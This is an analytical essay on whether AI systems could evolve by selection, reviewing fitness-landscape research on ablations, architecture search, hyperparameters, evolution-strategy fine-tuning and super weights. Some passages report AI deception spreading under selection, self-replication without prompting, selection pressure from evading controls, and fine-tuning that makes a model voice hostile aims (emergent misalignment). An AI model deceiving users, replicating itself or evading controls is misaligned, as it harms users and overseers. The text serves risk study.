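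In bacteria, selection usually built the transferred genes earlier in another lineage, perhaps one that faced no fitness valley. An AI module may come from a programmer, a training run or another AI system. The comparison with bacteria therefore works well for how modules spread, but much less well for where they come from. If a programmer wrote the module, Boudry and Friederich could fairly call the change a designed leap that selection later spread.

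Selection that accumulates small changes also makes the next improvement more likely to appear. The smooth case of the two-gene example shows this in a population of a million where mutation B occurs once in 100,000 births. If only ten individuals in each generation carry A, B will arise in one of their offspring about once in 10,000 generations. Once selection has spread A to everyone, B will arise in a carrier of A about ten times per generation. Selection doesn't cause either mutation, but without it the two would hardly ever occur together.

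Modules can accumulate in the same way. Twenty optional modules give about a million combinations. If their effects are independent, a developer or a market can find the best combination with about twenty comparisons, each testing the system with and without one module while the others are held fixed. If the modules interact strongly, one may help only when three others are present, and a population that adds one at a time can get stuck. With plug-and-play variation, accumulation still requires a smooth fitness landscape, but for changes to whole modules rather than to single weights or lines of code.

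Selection can also improve a module after it arrives. Rocha argues that foreign genes give bacteria material for tinkering, partly because a spare gene can change while the original keeps doing its job. One mutation in the resistance gene *bla*TEM-1 makes it effective against the antibiotic ceftazidime but less effective against ampicillin. If different plasmids carry the old and new versions, a cell can keep both for hundreds of generations, as long as it needs both. The spare copy lets the cell avoid the fitness valley. Developers can do something similar by adding an adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged.

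Records can then help determine how much selection contributed. Suppose a borrowed module immediately raises an agent's success rate from 40% to 70%, and selection among altered copies later brings it to 75%. The module's builder contributed 30 of the 35 percentage points. Judging by the accounts of the April paper, no one has published such a breakdown for a large population of AI agents.

The dangers that worry Hendrycks and Müller's group may begin with selection spreading a trait that already exists. If an agent can already deceive its users, perhaps because it learned to from human writing, selection can multiply it whatever the shape of the fitness landscape. For its descendants to get steadily better at deception, improvements would have to build on one another, unless they kept arriving ready-made.

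### The reply to Boudry and a test for evolvability

Boudry's letter said that Müller and colleagues overstated how close uncontrolled AI evolution is. In their July 2026 reply, they appealed to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Because the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of human society, they want policy to address the worst outcomes in that range. This argument concerns what to do under uncertainty and gives no reason to think that the fitness landscape is smooth or that dangerous evolution is near.

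They also argue that even human breeding of AI could go wrong, because tests of outward behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. For example, 10,000 independent tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a million uses. They cite findings that current AI systems can replicate themselves without explicit prompting, though they say this is not yet a result of evolution. They think deception could give AI systems leverage over people and so help the systems gain the ability to replicate with heritable variation. In the reply, they do not discuss whether that variation would come in steps that selection can accumulate.

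Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but think regulators cannot apply it without something to measure. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" of the whole system around a model, covering five properties:

- whether it can replicate or start new instances by itself
- whether prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code or policies persist in a heritable form
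- whether it has ways to vary, such as fine-tuning, merging or rewriting itself
- whether rewards, markets, benchmarks or the need to evade controls select among variants
- whether it has access to an environment such as browsers, cloud computing or robots

They consider this somewhat urgent because of systems like Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one continuous run. Most of the thresholds they suggest are prohibitions, such as no unsupervised self-deployment, or required safeguards, such as a way to revoke every variant, rather than points on a scale.

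The five properties would show whether a system has what selection requires, but a system could have all five and still improve very little. Suppose two populations of agents both copy themselves, vary and compete. In one, most small changes alter performance slightly, and in the other they alter it almost at random. Both populations would get the same assessment, although only the first could accumulate many small improvements. Adding continuity to the list would distinguish them. Rana and Singh already want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, adapters, merges and other heritable parts. If developers also recorded test scores before and after each change, researchers could calculate how closely altered copies match their parents' performance. The records would have to include discarded variants, because the survivors alone would make the landscape look smoother than it is.

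## The view that designers and selection face the same landscape

Boudry and Friederich think direction is the main difference between AI and paradigm evolution. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, argues that direction matters much less. In Spiro's view, the shape of the fitness landscape determines the statistics of change, whether random mutation or an engineer does the searching. Engineers find improvements more often than mutation does, but the effects of their changes follow the same kind of distribution as the effects of mutations in viruses and flies. If that is right, what biologists know about selection on such landscapes should largely apply to AI.

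### Removing parts from neural networks

Biologists summarize a set of mutations by its distribution of fitness effects, which gives the shares of harmful, neutral and beneficial mutations and the sizes of their effects. AI researchers produce similar data when they run ablations, in which they remove or alter only one component of a network and report how the score changes.

Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 papers, most of them about vision or language. To make them comparable, Spiro divided each change in score by the full model's score, so a fall from 80 to 76 counts as a loss of 5%. The main analysis covers the 568 major ablations, in which researchers removed a whole component. Of these, 68% made the model worse, 19% made no real difference and 13% made it better. The 213 minor ablations, such as a changed training setting, were harmful less often (51%) and neutral more often (32%).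 Spiro estimates that 1 to 6% of mutations are beneficial in the organisms used for comparison.

The distribution of effect sizes also resembles those found in biology. Most effects are small, and the few very large ones are mostly harmful. After Spiro rescaled the data, the AI distribution was closest to those of fruit flies and yeast. Spiro attributes the extra beneficial changes in AI to engineers, who act as a "sighted mutagen" because they try changes they expect to help. Since the rest of the distribution has the same shape as in biology, Spiro concludes that the landscape produces that shape.

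### Why the match with biology is weak

The 13% is a poor measure of foresight. Researchers usually remove a component to show that it was useful, so they expect the score to fall. If it rises, they can drop the component before publishing, and the paper then describes a network without it. A better measure would count how often engineers' proposed additions help, including the abandoned ones, which ablation studies don't record. Spiro concedes that published ablations may over-represent successful architectures.

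The share of changes that help also depends on how good the design already is. In the earlier example of a design with 20 parts that do not interact, a quarter of single changes help when 15 parts are in their better state, but only one in 20 helps when 19 are. The landscape is the same smooth one in both cases. So the higher share in AI could simply mean that networks are further from their peaks than flies are.

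The way the data were gathered is also a problem. Spiro collected 140 of the ablations by hand, and none of them was beneficial. A language model extracted the other 795 from papers, and 15.3% of those were beneficial. Spiro explains that the hand-collected set contains only removals, while the language model also picked up substitutions that improved performance. But the 13% figure is for removals too. If all 140 hand-collected cases are among the 568 major ablations, about 17% of the remaining 428 must be beneficial, and a gap between 0% and 17% is far too large to be chance. Part of the gap may come from measures such as error rate, where a higher number is worse, because Spiro's formula counts any rise as a gain. Spiro describes no correction for this in the methods section.

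Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the eight organisms, the virus VSV and the bacterium *E. coli*, and for *E. coli* they covered only one gene. For the other six, Spiro generated artificial samples from published summary statistics. The match in shape with flies and yeast is therefore a match with reconstructed data, as Spiro acknowledges.

The changes also differ in size. Spiro likens major ablations to knocking out a gene, but the VSV data come from changes to single letters of the virus's genetic code. Those changes were harmful 69% of the time, close to the 68% for major ablations. The minor ablations, which Spiro likens to single-letter changes, were harmful 51% of the time, which is close to the figure for fruit flies. The eight organisms range from 45% to 72% harmful, so almost any result in the upper half of the scale would have resembled one of them.

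The rescaling is a more basic problem for anyone interested in continuity. Spiro adjusted each distribution to have the same average and spread before comparing their shapes, so two distributions can match perfectly even if the typical effect is a hundred times larger in one than in the other. Godfrey-Smith's C concerns the size of fitness differences, and the adjustment removes that information.

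Even a perfectly measured distribution of fitness effects would provide little information about peaks and valleys. In the two-gene example, either single change to the best variant, AB, lowers fitness from 1.2 to 1.1 in the smooth case and to 0.9 in the valley case. All the single changes are harmful in both cases, although the smooth landscape has one peak and the other has two. Another limitation is that ablations measure benchmark scores rather than competitive success.

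### Whether any machine would look the same

Spiro also objects that removing random parts from a Boeing 737 or a large computer program might give the same distribution of effects. Most removals would do some harm, a few would be disastrous, and hardly any would help. Software engineers do something similar when they delete or alter statements in a program to check whether their tests fail as they should. Spiro grants that the effects there are also skewed towards harm, with heavy tails. If so, the distribution would show only that networks consist of parts that do different jobs, which was not in dispute.

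Two of Spiro's replies concern the distribution itself, and neither fits the reported numbers. Spiro says that a parameter describing the shape of the harmful effects falls within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6 for AI, but the reported value is 0.65. Spiro also says that larger changes are more often harmful, as in biology, with replacements of a component falling between removals and minor changes. But replacements were harmful 72% of the time, more often than removals.

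The remaining replies use evidence other than ablations. Spiro counted 125 named architectures that appeared between 2012 and 2024. Their running total follows an S-shaped curve almost perfectly, much as the number of species can after a mass extinction, but a running total can only rise, and many smooth curves fit such data well. Spiro also lists 14 features, such as attention (a way for a network to weight some parts of its input more than others), that different research groups invented three to five times. Lewontin argued similarly from the repeated evolution of fins and flukes, but his argument only works for unrelated lineages. AI researchers read each other's papers, so Spiro accepts that the counts are upper bounds.

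I would not, then, put much weight on the resemblance to biology.

The underlying claim could still be true. Researchers can test it more directly by building every design in some small space and looking at the landscape.

### Mapping every architecture in a small space

Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *NAS-Bench-101*, did this for networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. Each network stacks copies of one building block with at most seven nodes and nine connections, and each inner node performs one of three operations. These limits allow about 423,000 distinct architectures. The researchers trained each one three times at each of four training lengths, for a total of over five million trained networks.

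Two architectures are neighbours if they differ in one operation or one connection. Ying and colleagues took a long random walk through the space and found that close architectures tend to have similar accuracy. The correlation fades with distance, and beyond about six edits they could not distinguish it from noise. A randomly chosen architecture has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of being one of the best, but 35% of the space lies within six edits of one. This closeness helps a search that makes small edits considerably, though it does not guarantee an uphill path.

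Single edits usually have modest effects. Replacing the largest of the three operations with a smaller one lowers accuracy by 1.16 percentage points on average, and replacing it with a simple pooling step lowers it by 1.99 points. Some of the best architectures still contain pooling steps, so an operation's effect depends on what surrounds it. Replacing the largest operation with the smaller one also cuts training time by about 14%. A developer who pays for computing might therefore prefer the less accurate network, which is a reason not to treat accuracy as fitness.

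Much of the remaining ruggedness arises because training starts from random weights, so the same architecture reaches a slightly different accuracy each time. White, Nolen and Savani (2020), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape in Neural Architecture Search*, measured how much this matters in a smaller space of 15,625 architectures. They ran a simple hill-climber from every architecture, moving to the best neighbour until no neighbour was better. They used accuracies averaged over three training runs, accuracies from a single run, and random numbers in place of the real accuracies.

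| Accuracy used | Local peaks | Starts that reach the best architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Average of three runs | 21 | 47.4% |
| Single run | 55 | 6.7% |
| Random numbers | 616 | 0.7% |

The last row matches the formula for a maximally rugged landscape. Each architecture has 24 neighbours, so it should be a peak with probability 1/25. That predicts 625 peaks, about thirty times as many as the real landscape has. Huang and colleagues saw a similar effect of noise on their artificial landscape. Noise a fifth as large as the spread in fitness lowered the walk correlation from 0.115 to 0.087.

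Averaging over training runs reveals the smoother landscape, but a developer who can afford only one run per design has to search the noisy one. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, the noise lowers S because a design succeeds partly by accident, while C for the designs themselves may be high. Biologists who measured each mutant only once would have the same trouble telling low S from low C.

These spaces are also much less varied than the space of all possible networks. Every architecture in the table of Ying and colleagues has the same outer structure and uses operations that engineers already knew to work, and most exceed 90% accuracy. The results therefore provide little evidence about a move to an entirely different kind of network.

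### Training settings

Developers also choose hyperparameters, which are settings that the network does not learn. Two important ones are the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, and the batch size, which is how much data each step uses. A small change in either can produce very different weights, but the trained networks may still perform equally well.

Pushak and Hoos (2022), in *AutoML Loss Landscapes*, tested whether hyperparameter landscapes have one basin of low loss or several. They started from the best setting and looked for a path to every other setting along which the loss never fell, allowing for measurement uncertainty. Any setting they could not reach this way belongs to a separate basin. They could run the test on seven complete landscapes, and five showed no sign of a second basin. In the other two, both from small neural networks, they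 could not reach 3 and 41 of the 62,208 settings, and the separate basins were shallow.

None of the landscapes was convex, meaning bowl-shaped throughout, and the neural networks' hyperparameters interacted strongly. In about a fifth to a quarter of each neural network landscape, the result depended on an interaction among all nine hyperparameters. Yet when Pushak and Hoos tuned the hyperparameters one at a time, in any order, they reached a setting statistically tied with the best, so strong epistasis did not trap the search. In line with Fisher's view, there was often a way around a barrier when all the hyperparameters could vary, even if it blocked the way when only one or two could.

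One apparent barrier was an accident of measurement. Pushak and Hoos first tried three values of one hyperparameter of XGBoost, a method that is not a neural network, and the middle value did terribly. Four of its five runs had exceeded a time limit of 960 seconds, and the software recorded each as a total failure. When they tried 21 values, the barrier disappeared. A time limit can turn a slight difference in speed into a large difference in score, and a market or a benchmark with a strict cut-off could do the same.

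Most of these models are tiny by current standards, but more recent experiments on language models also show loss changing smoothly near the best settings. In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 3,700 language models with up to a billion weights, using nearly a million hours of processor time. When they varied learning rate and batch size for a given model size and amount of data, the loss formed a single bowl with a flat area around the bottom. The best settings also shifted predictably. By their formula, doubling the training data raises the best batch size by about half. The formula's settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best found by exhaustive search. But their learning rates spanned only about an elevenfold range, so the bowl lies within a region where training generally works.

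Sometimes a developer can change one setting with almost no effect on a model's performance, but only by adjusting another setting too. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the lowest achievable loss differed by at most 0.001 between batches of 256,000 and a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers searched for the best learning rate again at each batch size. By their fitted formula, the best rate rises about 2.2 times when the batch size quadruples. The good settings therefore lie along a ridge in the landscape, and a developer who changes only the batch size moves off it.

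Bu, Xu and Mao (2026), in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I*, found that soon after training begins, the loss behaves much as it would on a convex surface, although the actual surface is not convex. This let them predict how loss depends on the learning rate for training runs up to 80 times longer and models up to 70 times larger than those they had fitted. Such predictions would fail if small changes in the setting caused large, irregular changes in the result.

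In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 networks with randomly chosen settings on each of three tasks, one of which was pretraining a small language model. Near the best settings, the loss was roughly quadratic, so halving the distance to the optimum cuts the excess loss to about a quarter. Random variation between training runs was also about the same everywhere there. This smooth region took up a third to a half of the space they searched, and the surface outside it was more complicated. That share depends on which space they chose, however, and they recommend searching within bounds a researcher would normally consider sensible.

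### The fractal edge of training

If the learning rate is too high, each step overshoots, the errors grow and training diverges, leaving a useless network. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped the boundary between settings that train and settings that diverge. He used a network with only 272 weights and varied two learning rates over a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 points, so each picture took about 17 million training runs. He then doubled the magnification about 50 times. New detail kept appearing across more than ten orders of magnitude in scale in all six versions of the experiment.

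Here small changes can bring large and unpredictable differences, and making the changes smaller may not help. If the boundary were an ordinary curve, halving the size of a change would halve the share of settings from which that change could cross it. For a fractal boundary with dimension D, halving the change multiplies the share by 2<sup>D − 2</sup>. Torkamandi's *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) gives the dimensions of Sohl-Dickstein's boundaries as 1.17 to 1.98. At 1.17, halving the change reduces the share to 56% of its previous value, not much worse than for an ordinary curve. At 1.98, it reduces the share only to 99%, so continuity in such a region is low at almost any step size.

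Torkamandi found the same kind of boundary in a small transformer trained to predict letters in Shakespeare. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and this one had 95,973 weights, around ten thousand times fewer than the largest models of Li and colleagues. A chaotic border surrounded a stable region. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* suggests such borders may not depend on anything specific to these networks.

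This 2024 paper reports that adding ripples to a very simple loss function produces a fractal border once the ripples are strong enough to make the loss non-convex.

It is less clear how often developers meet the border. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which regions to magnify, and says that this biases the pictures. He also points out that parts of the border are not fractal, such as where the first layer learns extremely slowly and training reduces to a simple problem with a known solution. But he notes that the best settings usually lie near the edge of instability, so a developer who keeps improving the settings will tend to move towards it.

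The fractal border may be compatible with the flat area that Li and colleagues found around the best settings, because the two results concern very different step sizes. Each learning rate in Li and colleagues' grid was about 41% higher than the one before, while the pictures of the border show detail at differences of far less than a billionth. A coarse grid could miss a thin fractal strip, but it would be unlikely to miss failures scattered throughout a good region, and Lourie and colleagues would probably have noticed such failures among their thousands of runs. The landscape is most likely a broad, gentle area with a cliff on one side. Developers can often see a run diverging and stop it early, so a failed run need not harm them much more than a lethal mutation harms a large population.

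### Region, step size and the source of the change

*Architecture-Aware Minimization (A$^2$M)* (2025) compares architectures with their immediate neighbours in the space of 15,625 that White and colleagues used. Neighbours of highly accurate architectures had similar accuracy, while neighbours of poor and middling ones often differed a great deal. The same pattern appeared in a space of about 10<sup>18</sup> architectures. Selection among variants of an already successful network may therefore work well even if selection starting from a bad one would not. The pattern also limits what ablations of published networks can show about the rest of design space.

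Smoothness also depends on the kind of change. Pushak and Hoos describe a 2020 study by Rodrigues and colleagues, who let image-recognition networks evolve through three kinds of mutation. Changes to the training settings gave the smoothest response, and changes to the network's layout gave the most rugged. Even among layouts, smoothness varies from one design space to another. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) reports that neighbouring layouts resemble each other least, though still noticeably, in the space of Ying and colleagues. It adds that this resemblance strongly affects the performance of evolutionary search but not of random search, which does not use neighbours.

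Those findings are a problem for Spiro, because the landscape depends on which models count as neighbours, and the method of search partly determines that. If a random mutation that swaps one operation lowers fitness, an engineer who makes the same swap and adjusts the learning rate to suit it might get a small improvement.

*Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025), for example, maps the algorithms that language models write by repeatedly revising earlier attempts. The landscapes were rugged, especially for scheduling-type problems with huge numbers of possible combinations. They also had many peaks of similar height, so a search that gets stuck on one may not lose much, as in the NK simulation with K = 1. But the structure of the landscape also varied with the language model that proposed the changes. These algorithms were ordinary programs,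 so the result may not carry over directly to neural networks, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the searcher doesn't affect the landscape's statistics.

Researchers could use the published tables of architectures to test Spiro's claim with little compute. They could take the same starting designs, collect edits from a random generator, engineers and several language models, and look up the accuracy of each result. If the landscape alone determines the shape of the distribution, the sources should differ only in how often their edits help. If engineers' edits also produce fewer disastrous results, or effects of a different typical size, then the way people search also affects the distribution.

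## Whether small changes to a model's weights change its behaviour only a little

In the studies that mapped design spaces, researchers trained each network from scratch after every change. Developers more often start from a trained model and change its weights. Random noise is the simplest such change to study because nobody chooses its direction.

### Fine-tuning with random noise

An evolution strategy improves a network without calculating the slope of the loss. It makes several copies of a parent model, adds different small random numbers to each copy's weights, and scores every copy on a task. It then moves the parent's weights towards the copies that scored above average and away from those that scored below. Suppose three copies score 40, 50 and 60. The strategy adds a small fraction of the third copy's random numbers to the parent's weights and subtracts the same fraction of the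 first copy's. The second copy's numbers have no effect because its score was average. The next round starts from this new parent.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They changed every weight and needed only 30 copies per round. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million weights, so the method had seemed impractical for language models. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 950 can be made from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, the usual method for such tasks, which makes rewarded outputs more likely.

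| Model | Accuracy before | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points across all seven models. This would be impossible on a maximally rugged landscape, where the weighted noise would be a random step.

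The landscape may still not be smooth at every point. Qiu and colleagues suspect that it is jagged and that the noise smooths it out, because each round responds to average performance across a neighbourhood. They had no direct evidence for this, but later measurements partly support it.

### Improvement when every copy is worse

Some of the same researchers later trained Qwen2.5 7B on 800 small Sudoku puzzles (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*). At first, a good share of the copies beat the parent. Partway through training, almost none did, yet the parent kept improving. The researchers saw the same pattern on Countdown, in another language model and in an image network with only 60,000 weights.

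In a space with billions of dimensions, random noise moves every copy almost the same distance from the parent. The copies therefore all lose about the same amount by leaving a good spot, and the differences between their scores still indicate which directions are better. Combining the copies cancels most of the noise, so the parent moves much less than they do. With the settings Dailey and colleagues used, each copy was about 84 units from the parent in straight-line distance, while the parent moved only about 8. In their mathematical model, the loss from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it is about 120 times smaller for the parent's step than for a copy.

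Even in that short step, the parent moves about 15,000 units in directions that don't help with the task for every unit of useful movement. If most directions in weight space were steep, this much irrelevant movement would ruin the model.

The landscape is rougher at a finer scale. Dailey and colleagues moved the weights along a random line and found that accuracy rose and fell over distances far shorter than the noise they used in training. The model always chose its most probable next word, so random sampling did not cause these fluctuations. A tiny change in the weights can change one word, which can then change the rest of the answer. One changed answer moves the score by two percentage points on a set of 50 puzzles but by only an eighth of a point on a set of 800, so average performance can change gradually even when individual answers change abruptly.

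Once all the copies are worse than the parent, selection that replaces the parent with the best copy would lower performance. With noise a tenth as large, some copies beat the parent, but training was much slower because the wobble hid the differences between good and bad directions. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best copy's direction, with a scaled-down step, the model improved, but less than when they combined the directions of all 30 copies. An evolution strategy can therefore make better use of a smooth landscape than selection of whole variants can.

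*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that this direct kind of evolution strategy is ineffective and unstable in language models, because so little of each step points in a useful direction. Each step is indeed mostly irrelevant movement, but the successful runs show that this movement is often harmless. The number of copies a run needs varies. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that a model with half a billion weights deteriorated late in training with 8 or 16 copies per round but kept improving with 32. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), the number of copies needed to get a usable signal depends on how finely the score distinguishes between answers. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, an answer can get closer to correct without its score changing.

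### Specialists near the pretrained weights

A single random change to a model's weights sometimes improves the model without any further training. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The share of changes that improved performance on a given task rose steadily with model size. On some tasks most changes helped, a far larger share than Spiro gives for mutations in organisms.

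Gan and Isola tested 500 small weight changes on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry, and found that the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others. Small changes can therefore improve a model on one task, but they may not be enough to make it better at everything.

They reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next point on a curve. When they trained it on many kinds of curve, small random changes to its weights produced a variety of plausible continuations, some of which fitted a new straight line better than the original network's prediction did. In an untrained network, such changes hardly affected the shape of the predictions. A network trained only on straight lines already predicted them almost perfectly, which left little to improve. Varied training seems to leave a network only small weight changes away from many specialised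 versions of itself.

Gan and Isola generated up to 5,000 altered models, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and combined their answers by vote. The results rivalled those of reinforcement learning, but many of the gains were superficial. On a set of school mathematics problems, 19.0% of the answers became correct only because their format was now acceptable, while 12.3% became correct on questions that the original model had got wrong. Only 0.7% went from right to wrong.

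Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but showed that they do not require changing the weights. They instead added a fixed random bias to the model's scores for possible next words, selected the best 50 such biases, and took a vote as before. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, while adding noise to the weights raised it to 74.7%. On Countdown, voting among ordinary random samples from the unchanged model did about as well as either method.

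This weakens the case that selection could build on the specialists. Most of the measured gain came from 50 models voting, which is not a trait that one model can pass on. When Dufour and colleagues averaged the selected models' weights into a single model, its Countdown accuracy was 68.4%, only slightly above the original 66.6%. But Dufour and colleagues do not rule out useful structure near the pretrained weights, and their analysis also helps the case for continuity by showing that small changes to the weights act mainly by slightly shifting the scores of possible next words.

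Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, suggest why such small changes can be useful. They fine-tuned 18 language models by adding a set of numbers at each layer, the same for every input. Average accuracy on 17 tasks rose from 62.0% to 74.6%, practically the same as with a common type of adapter that has hundreds of times as many adjustable numbers. They conclude that the models already had the abilities and that fine-tuning only got them to use those abilities. Learning an arbitrary letter cipher and a lookup table, which the models could not have known, depended more on changes that varied with the input. If the conclusion is right, the specialists near a pretrained model mostly rearrange what it can already do, and their density is little evidence of whether small steps could build an entirely new ability.

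### Why random changes ever help in so many dimensions

R. A. Fisher's geometric model of 1930 seems to imply that random changes should almost never improve a large network. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, describe it as follows. An organism has n traits, each with an ideal value, so it is a point in n-dimensional space at some distance d from the optimum. A mutation moves it a distance r in a random direction and helps if it ends up closer to the optimum. When n is large, the share of helpful mutations is the part of a standard normal distribution that lies above

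x = r√n / (2d)

When an organism has many traits, a random mutation moves it almost entirely at right angles to the direction of the optimum, and that sideways movement takes it further away. If the mutation's size is a tenth of the distance to the optimum, 31% of mutations help when there are 100 traits, but fewer than one in a million help when there are 10,000. Fisher concluded that complex adaptations must be built from small steps.

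If each weight in a model with a billion weights were a separate trait, and the noise were typically 0.001 per weight, the total step would be about 32 units long. For even 16% of such steps to help, the optimum would have to be 500,000 units away, or about 16 units per weight, which is far larger than most weights. Yet Gan and Isola found helpful changes easily.

This is probably because far fewer dimensions matter for a given task. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) found that adjusting just 200 numbers, projected at random into the full weight space, could achieve 90% of full fine-tuning's performance on a paraphrase recognition test. If only 200 directions matter and the optimum is one unit away along them, noise of 0.001 per weight gives x = 0.1, and 46% of random changes help. Liang, Song and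 colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* that most improvement comes from a small set of sharply curved directions.

Distance from the optimum also matters. A pretrained model is a compromise among many tasks, so it can be far from the optimum for any one of them. As fine-tuning brings it closer, d falls, x rises and fewer random changes help, as in the Sudoku experiment. That result doesn't require billions of important dimensions either. By Dailey and colleagues' formula, 18 equally curved directions could be enough to put the average copy three standard deviations below its parent.

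Fisher's model also shows how ruggedness can arise from a smooth peak. Suppose an organism is 10 units from the optimum along one trait, and two mutations each move it 8 units in the right direction. Either one alone leaves it 2 units short, but both together take it 6 units past the optimum, an overshoot that smaller mutations would avoid. Each 8-unit mutation helps by itself but harms when the other is present, so the genetic landscape has two separate peaks. Hwang and colleagues show that when many fixed mutations can combine, the number of such peaks grows exponentially with the number of mutations.

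### Single weights that ruin a model

However, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can destroy a language model's ability to produce text. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of words it is choosing between at each step, rose about a thousandfold. Llama-7B has one such weight, according to *The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of the research. Removing thousands of other unusually large weights, including some larger than that one, did little damage.

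The critical weight produces a very large signal early in the network. This signal persists through later layers and lowers the probability of common words such as "the". Without the weight, those words become more probable, at the expense of words that carry meaning.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by removing the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. In five other models they removed the largest weights, with no measurable effect, so size alone does not identify a critical weight. In OLMo-7B, one of the models that collapsed, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model could still often pick the best of four answers when it could barely generate text, so the test score alone would have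 understated the change in its behaviour.

These cliffs make the landscape rugged for only some kinds of variation. They resemble lethal mutations, which Burian's qualification allows for. A weight removed at random from a model with seven billion would almost never be a critical one, and adding noise of 0.001 barely changes a large weight. Compression is riskier because developers round or delete many weights to save memory, and Apple recommends keeping the critical ones precise.

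Training can also harm a model if it concentrates on the wrong weights. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B, its accuracy on the science test fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy from 61% to 64%.

### Distance in weights and change in behaviour

The straight-line distance between two sets of weights is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. Two networks can be far apart and still behave identically because, as Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, reordering the units within a layer, along with their connections, changes a network's position in weight space but none of its outputs. This complicates any search for paths between separately trained models.

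Fine-tuning methods also differ in how far they move the weights to get a similar result. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that evolution strategies move them orders of magnitude further than GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, and suggests that this may make models forget other skills. But when Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give shorter answers, its outputs diverged from the original model's about half as much with an evolution strategy as with GRPO, at similar levels of reward. They measured this on question-answering prompts, so the model may still have become worse at unrelated tasks.

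The size of a change to the weights does matter beyond some point. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe a basin around a pretrained model. Models inside it perform almost identically, while those outside it lose all their abilities. Within this basin for basic ability, they also found smaller basins for particular skills, such as mathematics, coding and safety. A model could therefore leave its safety basin and still write fluently.

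*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves that if only a few directions in weight space affect safety, a random update to the weights will almost always be nearly perpendicular to them and do little harm. But it reports that real fine-tuning systematically departs from this prediction. The slope that fine-tuning follows can point along the few directions that matter for a behaviour other than the one being trained.

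### Narrow training with broad effects

In the best-known example, from *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful or hostile aims. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

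The controls help identify the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The training answers for the security class were just as insecure, but the assistant did not appear to be deceiving the user.

In Lewontin's terms, this is a failure of quasi-independence. The training targeted one characteristic, the code the model writes, but changed many others. A developer who selected models by their coding alone could change their attitude to users without noticing. The result of Gröger and colleagues suggests how this might happen. If fine-tuning mostly adds the same push to every input, the push that makes a model sabotage code may also affect its answers about politics or boredom.

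The failure is not complete, because Lewontin requires only that *some* ways of changing a characteristic leave the rest undisturbed. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained a model that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, though they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, ordinary fine-tuning tended to produce the broadly misaligned version, which was more stable and achieved a lower loss for a given size of change in the weights.

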